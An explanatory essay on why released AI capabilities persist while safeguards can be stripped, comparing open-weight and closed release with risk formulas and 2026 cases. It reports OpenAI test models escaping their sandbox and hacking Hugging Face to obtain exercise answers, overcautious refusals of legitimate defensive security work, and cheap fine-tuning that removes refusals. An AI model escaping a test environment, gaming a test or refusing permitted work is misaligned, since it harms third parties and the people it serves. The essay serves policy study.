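# Why AI capabilities spread permanently while AI safeguards can be removed

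## How AI models are released, copied and trained to refuse

AI researchers and governments have argued for several years about an imbalance between what AI models can do and the safeguards meant to keep people from doing harm with them. Once a company publishes a model, or a rival builds one as good, the ability remains available. But people who hold a copy can remove the safeguards, and the next developer may never add them. Most of the argument concerns abilities that could do great damage in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. The argument depends on what a model is, who holds it and where its safeguards are.

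### What a model is and how it learns to refuse

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Each number, called a weight, sets the strength of a connection in a network. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs.

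In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network so that it learns to predict what comes next. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage, which also uses most of the computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text it receives and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

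Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It can make a general model better at reading X-rays or drafting contracts, and developers use similar methods to turn a base model into an assistant. That work includes refusal training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or scores its answers to such requests and rewards refusals. This changes the weights slightly, and the model then declines most such requests.

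OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8-gibibyte file, which fits in the memory of a single high-end graphics processor. Training the model took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 240 years on one chip, while downloading it over a 100-megabit home connection takes about an hour and a half. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and later taught the model to refuse by training it to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The model's knowledge and its refusals are stored in the same file, and anyone who has the file can change either.

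### Open and closed release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and everyone else sends requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them through a paid service, and some developers of open-weight models also publish their code and training data. The distinction that matters for the spread of capabilities is whether outsiders can download the weights, because anyone who does has their own copy.

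People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and much of the code. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can run and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that access to the weights therefore matters more for risk than the licence does. Licences can forbid particular uses, but developers struggle to enforce them. For example, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the terms prohibited it.

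Downloading an open-weight model takes little skill. On Hugging Face, the main public repository, the page for the Chinese model *GLM-5.3* provides a few lines of code that download and run it, though the hardware needed for a large model is harder to get. Companies don't necessarily lose money by giving weights away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that developers such as Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and hosted access to a model that others run themselves.

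### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people using a model for harm. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, mainly through refusal training but also by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining text. The rest operate outside the model, on the developer's own machines: filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, account bans, identity checks before a customer gets riskier functions and, as a last resort, switching the model off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, combines both kinds, so that a user who gets around the model's refusal training must still get past the monitoring.

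Many of a model's safeguards can sit outside its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists. Both use the same weights. Anthropic said at the launch that they differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check Fable's traffic. When the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. They also check for distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For Mythos users, the cybersecurity checks are off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions.

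Since the weights never leave the company, Anthropic can revise these rules at any time. In August it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless questions, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It can also withdraw a model. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States (Fortune, 2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by that night the company had disabled both models for every customer. It later restored them.

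Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't add protections or revoke access. OpenAI conceded this about gpt-oss, and acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A developer can ship filters with the weights, which are useful to honest businesses, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. The safeguards around a model therefore depend on someone controlling access to it, and the developer loses that control when others download the weights.

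### Three separate claims

The imbalance between capabilities and safeguards comes down to three claims, and they need separate evidence:

1. Nobody can recall a capability once someone has released or reproduced it.
2. Anyone who holds a copy of a model can remove its safeguards.
3. A new developer can build a comparable model and leave the safeguards out.

Once a model's weights are published, recalling them is practically impossible. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model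 that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

When a developer keeps a model's weights secret, whether its capabilities spread permanently depends on what rivals can do. They may steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025. They may distil the model by training their own on its outputs; some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Or they may develop the same capabilities independently. All these routes, along with open release, are called diffusion. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete tools for cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. By late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3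 had strong abilities of the same kind. Its developer, Z.ai, had already published the weights. This case shows that rivals can reproduce a capability, but a single case can't establish how long that usually takes.

The evidence that safeguards can be removed is more direct, because people often remove them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A copy without its refusal training is called a stripped model. Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes what a model will do much more than what it knows. Casper and colleagues also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only try to make removal more laborious.

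Removing a model's safeguards does not make it more capable, so the danger of a stripped model depends on what it could already do. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early survey of the risks, notes that adding a dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter and requires a purpose-made dataset, computing power and expertise. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to add such abilities by fine-tuning the model for biological and cyber harm with its own training tools. The company's internal safety group concluded that the model still did not reach the level of danger that OpenAI classes as "High".

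A model can lack safeguards without any attack, because its developer can release it without them. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after minimal evaluation. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in this category, describing it as released "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in that verdict. Whether or not the verdict is right, even a safeguard that no holder could remove would work only if developers chose to use it.

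### Why the number of holders matters

Knowledge of how to make models safer also spreads, and nobody can recall it either. But a safeguard holds across all copies of a dangerous model only if every holder leaves it in place, while a capability survives as long as one copy does. With many holders, at least one is very likely to remove the safeguard, even if nearly all of them behave well.

Suppose *n* people each hold a copy, and each of them strips it with probability *p*. Any one holder leaves the safeguards alone with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one strips a copy is therefore

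1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 10,000 holders and *p* at 0.1%, the chance that at least one removes the safeguards is above 99.99%, and the average number who do is ten.

| Holders | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | above 99.99% | 63% |

The table also suggests how hard it would have to be to remove a safeguard inside the weights. Tamper resistance is the effort that someone who holds a model's weights needs to remove a safeguard. If better tamper resistance cut *p* a hundredfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the chance of a stripped copy among 10,000 holders would fall from near certainty to 9.5%. Among a million holders, it would remain near certainty. A closed model that nobody has stolen has only one holder, the developer,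 which usually has commercial and legal reasons to keep the safeguards on.

The formula assumes that holders act independently, but they share tools and instructions. One person's success therefore makes the next person's more likely, and a defence that stops one expert may stop them all. In the extreme case where all holders succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one stripped copy is *p*, however many holders there are. The thousands of stripped models already in circulation suggest that current models are far from that extreme. It is also hard to estimate *n*, because the 3 million monthly downloads include repeat and automated ones.

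More importantly, the formula counts how often people remove a model's safeguards, not how often harm follows. Someone may remove them out of curiosity, for research or because the model keeps refusing innocent questions. A person who does mean harm still needs a model capable enough to help and the means to act on what it provides. In one respect, however, the formula understates the risk, because anyone who removes the safeguards from a copy can post it for people who don't know how to remove them.

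### Harm by users and harm by models

The danger discussed so far is a person with bad intentions. Shah and colleagues call this misuse, where a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. They separate it from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for instance by giving its human overseers a persuasive answer that it has the information to recognise as wrong.

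A model stripped of its safeguards can be dangerous without having aims of its own, because it does what its holder asks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that techniques for making a system reliably follow human instructions also help make misuse possible. Progress against misalignment can therefore leave the risk of misuse unchanged or increase it. The two risks can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. If a published model turned out to have bad aims, its developer would be unable to withdraw it, just as it would be unable to withdraw a model that criminals had found useful.

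### Three positions

There are at least three positions on releasing model weights, though in public the dispute tends to look two-sided. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Some people want developers to withhold the weights of dangerous models and offer access only through services they can monitor and shut off. Others want the weights published, so that a few companies do not end up controlling a powerful technology and outsiders can study and adapt it. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever developers decide, and wants to use the time before they do to work on defences against any model, such as patching vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic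 DNA.

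## The case for withholding dangerous models

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next year. One that publishes them this year has no further choice to make. The case for withholding dangerous models starts from this difference, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.
2. Anyone who holds a copy can remove its safeguards cheaply.
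3. Among many holders, some will want to do harm.
4. Some of the harms they could do, above all biological ones, have no patch.
5. Publishing a model that is capable enough to help with such harms is therefore a permanent loss of control.

The case for withholding applies only to sufficiently dangerous models. There is little reason to withhold a model that only translates recipes, even though it could not be recalled once published and some of the people who download it might be criminals. The argument depends mostly on the claim that some harms cannot be prevented by patching. If defenders could quickly fix every weakness that a model helped attackers exploit, the danger would pass even though the weights stayed in circulation.

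### Harms without a patch

Computer security has a custom called responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it and, if they take too long, warns the public, even though the warning also reaches attackers. In *Random Developer's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer Random Developer (2025) points out that this works only if somebody can fix the flaw. Many weaknesses in the physical world have no fix, or only a very expensive one.

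Software is the easier case, though still a difficult one. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the wave of critical software flaws that became known in October 2026 and the rush of people and money into patching them. Emergency teams were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time. But once a program's users install a fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whichever model they use.

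The human immune system can't be updated like software, but "no patch" is too strong if taken literally, because vaccines, stockpiles of medicine, early detection of outbreaks and screening of DNA orders would all reduce the damage from an engineered disease. It is more defensible to say that these measures take much longer to build than an attack takes to prepare. The argument depends most on this claim, but the support for it is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well the measures would work against AI-enabled threats, and it cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

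It is also uncertain how much today's models would help an attacker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, but the tests didn't show that the models gave such help. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the agency also advised the government to build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. The agency based its conclusion on the models of 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

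Specialised biological AI tools, as opposed to general chatbots, have often already been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Someone who favours withholding can read these figures as a warning, but withholding the next tool would leave the existing ones available.

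### Cheap removal and hostile holders

The evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply is much firmer. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) took the largest chat model Meta had then published and fine-tuned it to stop refusing. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. The altered model refused under 1% of harmful requests and did about as well as the original on general tests.

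*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a reply to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, points out that some developers add few safeguards to begin with. Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place, since researchers have removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own paid fine-tuning service. But the developer can close such a service or screen what customers do with it.

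Some holders are almost certainly hostile. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Far fewer people would want to start an epidemic, and fewer still could carry out the laboratory work. But the argument doesn't require many such people, because a single success could be enough.

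### How its holders put it

Lermen and colleagues concluded from their experiment that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". They called publishing weights "an act of irreversible proliferation" and urged Meta to reconsider its policy. They accepted that open weights bring significant benefits, especially for some kinds of alignment research, but judged that future releases would do more harm than good.

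Official bodies tend to accept the premises of this argument without concluding that dangerous models should be withheld. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls open-weight releases "irreversible", but it makes no policy recommendations and grants that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, goes a little further. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in mid-2026, says that a developer who releases a model's weights loses the means to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. It concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But AISI describes the task as balancing that risk against real benefits, and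 doesn't call for a ban.

Monitoring may matter most in biology. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay on biosecurity, lists the ability to monitor use first among the safety advantages of closed models. A person planning an attack would probably need help with many steps, so a company that sees the requests has several chances to notice. If the person runs a model on their own machine, nobody else sees the requests.

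Some people inside the leading companies would withhold more than the weights. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. Withholding a model from the public does nothing about dangers that arise while its developer uses it internally. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI improving itself inside the frontier companies, which have far more computing power than anyone working with open models. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights to do so. This argument is about which danger to address first, and it doesn't weaken the argument about misuse.

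### Why nobody can patch old models

Researchers may well find better safeguards in the next few years. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, November 2026) argues that those improvements won't reach dangerous models already released. Mcmurchie expects that someone in 2035 will find it trivial to get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.2, while some of its capabilities, particularly biological ones, will be as deadly as they are now.

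Mcmurchie's example, Fable 5.2, doesn't fit his argument, as he partly acknowledges, because it is a closed model that Anthropic can still update or shut down. The argument applies to an open-weight equivalent, which he expects to appear before long. The developer of such a model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch, and the people most likely to keep the old version are those who want to misuse it.

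The protections in a published copy of a model are fixed on the day of release, while the methods for defeating them improve. A developer can test only against methods that already exist, but Lermen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safe open-weight model would have to withstand every method of attack that anyone might later invent.

A published model can also become more capable. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.2, so other groups with enough skill and computing power could try to improve the model too. Even if tests find a model harmless at release, they can't show what people will be able to turn it into two years later.

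How dangerous an old model remains depends on whether defenders can fix the weaknesses it exploits. A model that can find only the software flaws of 2026 will be of little use against updated systems, but instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way.

### Two models in June 2026

After the US Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected, according to Fortune. Within the same five days, another company published an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

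Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a cleverly worded request that gets past a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but said this order didn't meet that standard. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on July 1 (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

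Meanwhile, Z.ai had offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13 and published the full weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Until June 16, Z.ai could have switched the model off, as Anthropic had done with its own. Since then, anyone has been able to download the 1.51-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The MIT licence lets people use and alter the model with almost no conditions, and Z.ai advertised "no regional limits".

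AISI judged GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time of its tests, and said safeguards had mostly not hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. If someone discovers a serious danger in GLM-5.2, Z.ai can do little more than warn people.

The two cases differ in the models' capability as well as the form of release. GLM-5.2 was weaker, scoring 1,266 against Fable 5's 1,587 on a benchmark that rates AI-written business documents, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. There is also no evidence that disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prevented any harm. The episode shows that a government can have a closed model withdrawn within hours, which is useful when the government is right, but a mistaken withdrawal does harm. Anthropic's customers lost both models for more than two weeks. Such restrictions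 also make open-weight models more attractive, according to the same article, so a government that uses this power freely may drive people towards models that nobody can withdraw.

### If rivals will publish anyway

Withholding a model achieves little if a rival soon publishes one as good. Lermen and colleagues reasoned similarly about the model they had stripped of its safeguards. They kept its weights private but considered the risk of direct misuse low, partly because other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that would answer harmful requests. The relevant measure was marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

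Every developer can excuse a release by saying that it adds an acceptable amount of risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of such releases can add up to a large increase. A release can also help rivals catch up. In 2023 the ten most capable public models on Hugging Face's leaderboard were all derivatives of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

People who favour withholding can also accept that rivals will catch up but argue that the delay is useful. AISI calls it "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. In December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in codebreaking. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that month that some of AI's unexpected new abilities could have terrifying consequences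 if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

How much the delay is worth depends on its length compared with the time that defenders need. Suppose defenders start work as soon as the first developer has a dangerous model and need a time *T* to fix the weakness it exploits. A rival publishes an equivalent after a time *L*. If the first developer publishes at once, people are exposed for the whole of *T*. If it withholds the model, they are exposed only for *T* − *L*, or not at all when *L* is at least as long as *T*. With a delay of six months, which is within the range AISI measured for cyber capabilities, the results are:

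| Time needed for a fix | Exposure if the first developer publishes at once | Exposure if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | none |
| 6 months | 6 months | none |
| 3 years | 3 years | 2 years 6 months |
| no fix possible | permanent | permanent, starting 6 months later |

These figures hold only if defenders use the time. If they wait until the rival publishes, withholding only delays the same period of exposure. The calculation also leaves out who loses out during the wait, which supporters of open release consider a serious omission.

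Delaying a model's release is therefore most valuable for weaknesses that defenders can fix before the delay ends, such as many software flaws. It helps much less with harms that can't be patched, which are the ones that make the argument for withholding so strong. If a published model created a 1% chance of catastrophe every year and no remedy was expected, a six-month delay would avoid about half a percentage point of risk, after which the 1% annual risk would begin.

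For those harms, withholding works only if every developer that can build such a model does it, or if the delay lasts many years. The US government could force Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it had no such power over Z.ai. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders as soon as a developer in any country publishes the weights. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, since prevention alone isn't reliable once the weights are public.

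## The case for open release

People who favour open release mostly accept that published weights can't be recalled and that users can undo a model's refusals. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay on their side, concedes both points. But supporters argue that withholding a model may delay the people who would have used it for defence more than the attackers it is meant to stop. A foreign intelligence service or a rich criminal group can steal a closed model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival to publish something similar. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't do most of those things.

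### Marginal risk

A chatbot that accurately describes a dangerous virus sounds alarming, but Wikipedia may describe the virus just as well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the debate should be about marginal risk, measured against closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

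1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, but they didn't conclude that the six were wrong.

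Using these steps, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could use the new models too, with better access to their own systems. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and they saw no good defence.

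The 2024 assessment of software flaws relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at hacking, so somebody needs to redo the assessment. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models.

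Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparing a model with the technology of, say, 2023 from comparing it with the most dangerous models now available. If each release is compared only with the latest models, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If ten releases each raised the risk by 10%, together they would multiply it by about 2.6. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this gradual erosion of standards a "boiling frog" effect.

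OpenAI used the second kind of comparison when it published gpt-oss, concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard keeps shifting, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without comparable evaluations. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering everyone's lives.

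These are good objections to treating a low marginal risk as permission to publish. But withholding one more model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already in circulation, however irresponsible the earlier release was. Kapoor and colleagues themselves said their steps can't settle whether to release a model, because the steps don't include weighing risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

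### What people gain from holding the weights

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company. Companies regularly retire closed models, but a researcher who keeps a copy of an open one can repeat an experiment years later. Outsiders can also study an open model even if its developer doesn't want to discuss it. Kapoor and colleagues list these benefits along with some limits. Finding out how a bias got into a model, for instance, requires the training data, not just the weights. Open models may also increase competition among the companies that build on them, but they do little to increase it among the few companies that supply the chips.

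Open release also means that fewer people depend on the same supplier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and Washington began to discuss restrictions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Roughly 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, backed the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them make money from open models, but a recent event supports their warning. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable two closed models, and nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

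The letter also argues that open models are safer because more people can examine them and fix the problems they find, as with open-source software. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code and send out an update, but nobody knows how to correct a dangerous ability in a model as precisely.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered the letter within days. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026) and called for mandatory safety tests of all models, open and closed. He agreed that open models expand access and competition. But he rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

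### The Hugging Face incident

That same month, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and wanted AI to help analyze it.

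The team first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking exercises, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full abilities. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the exercises.

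Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, considered this a clear example of how open models make defence easier. In his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he pointed out that a closed model had carried out the attack, that other closed models had refused to help with the defence, and that an open one had then done the defensive work. Ng supports some safeguards, and wants models to refuse requests for detailed directions to hurt people. But he compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm mostly depending on how people use it, and he suspects some companies of exaggerating the danger to get their competitors regulated.

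Ng then had a similar experience, which he describes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security holes in OpenWorker, his open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model, so his team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some systematic evidence of the same problem. It covers 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live computer systems in a national competition. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive answers as refusals. The rate rose to 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. Mentioning authorisation, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the usual term for defenders), made refusals more common,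 at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for the other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the refused requests and resubmitted them, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%.

In that study, the open-weight model, Llama 3.3, refused least often, at 6.6%, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A defender who has the weights can also remove the remaining refusals, just as an attacker can. The models in the study date from 2024, so its percentages may not hold for current ones.

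The Hugging Face incident shows that safeguards on commercial models can block urgent defensive work, and that it helps to have a capable model on one's own machines. Hugging Face recommended preparing one in advance, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The incident is weaker evidence that publishing weights makes the world safer overall. The attack came from inside a company that keeps its best models closed, so neither publishing nor withholding weights would have prevented it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the incident mainly as a case of a misaligned AI going rogue, and the help from an open model, GLM-5.2, as a mitigating detail. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody has run a matched test of how much difference that model made.

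Developers of closed models can also let trusted defenders past the safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack, and in August it announced two new tiers of access for security professionals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Such access could solve much of the problem for defenders who apply in time and pass the checks, but Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, wasn't in the programme when it needed help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

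### Who would get the capability anyway

Commey modelled the argument about delay mathematically. Suppose a developer keeps a powerful new AI model closed. Attackers with the means to pursue a substitute find one at a rate of λ*S* per year, and defenders scattered across many organisations find one at a rate of λ*D*. Both rates are constant, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and its average wait is 1/λ years.

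If the developer publishes the weights instead, everyone has the capability at once. A group that would have had a substitute by year *t* is no better off at that date than it would have been anyway. If *q* is the model's usefulness to a group, the expected capability that release adds for that group at time *t* is therefore

*q* · e^(−λ*t*).

In Commey's baseline, λ*S* is 0.95 and λ*D* is 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Commey also considers opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble. They have almost no other way to get one, so their λ is close to zero. With equal usefulness for all three groups, the formula gives:

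| Time after release | Added for able attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | nearly *q* |

Defenders gain more than able attackers at every date because, without release, they would have waited longer for a substitute. This is the clearest argument for open release, but the advantage is small and easily lost. Commey's baseline assumes that the AI model is slightly more useful for attack (*q* = 1.10) than for defence (*q* = 0.95). Defenders still gain more after a year, by 0.47 to 0.43, but attackers gain slightly more during the first seven months. The case for release is much weaker if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers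 as for defenders after one year.

The last column of the table shows the main objection to open release. Even if able attackers gain little, release gives opportunists nearly the full capability, and there may be many of them. How much this matters depends on where able attackers would otherwise have found a substitute. If they would have stolen the weights, opportunists would have gone without. But if a rival was about to publish an equivalent model, opportunists would soon have had that too, and withholding would have delayed all three groups about equally. "They'll get it anyway" is therefore a much stronger argument for release when the alternative source is a rival's release rather than theft.

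### When release beats control

Commey then asks when it is better to publish a model than to keep it under control. Faster substitution by attackers always favours publishing, because control then prevents less. In the simplest version of the calculation there can be a threshold rate, below which control is better and above which release is. With a little rearrangement, release is better when

*N* > *h* / (λ*S* + ρ).

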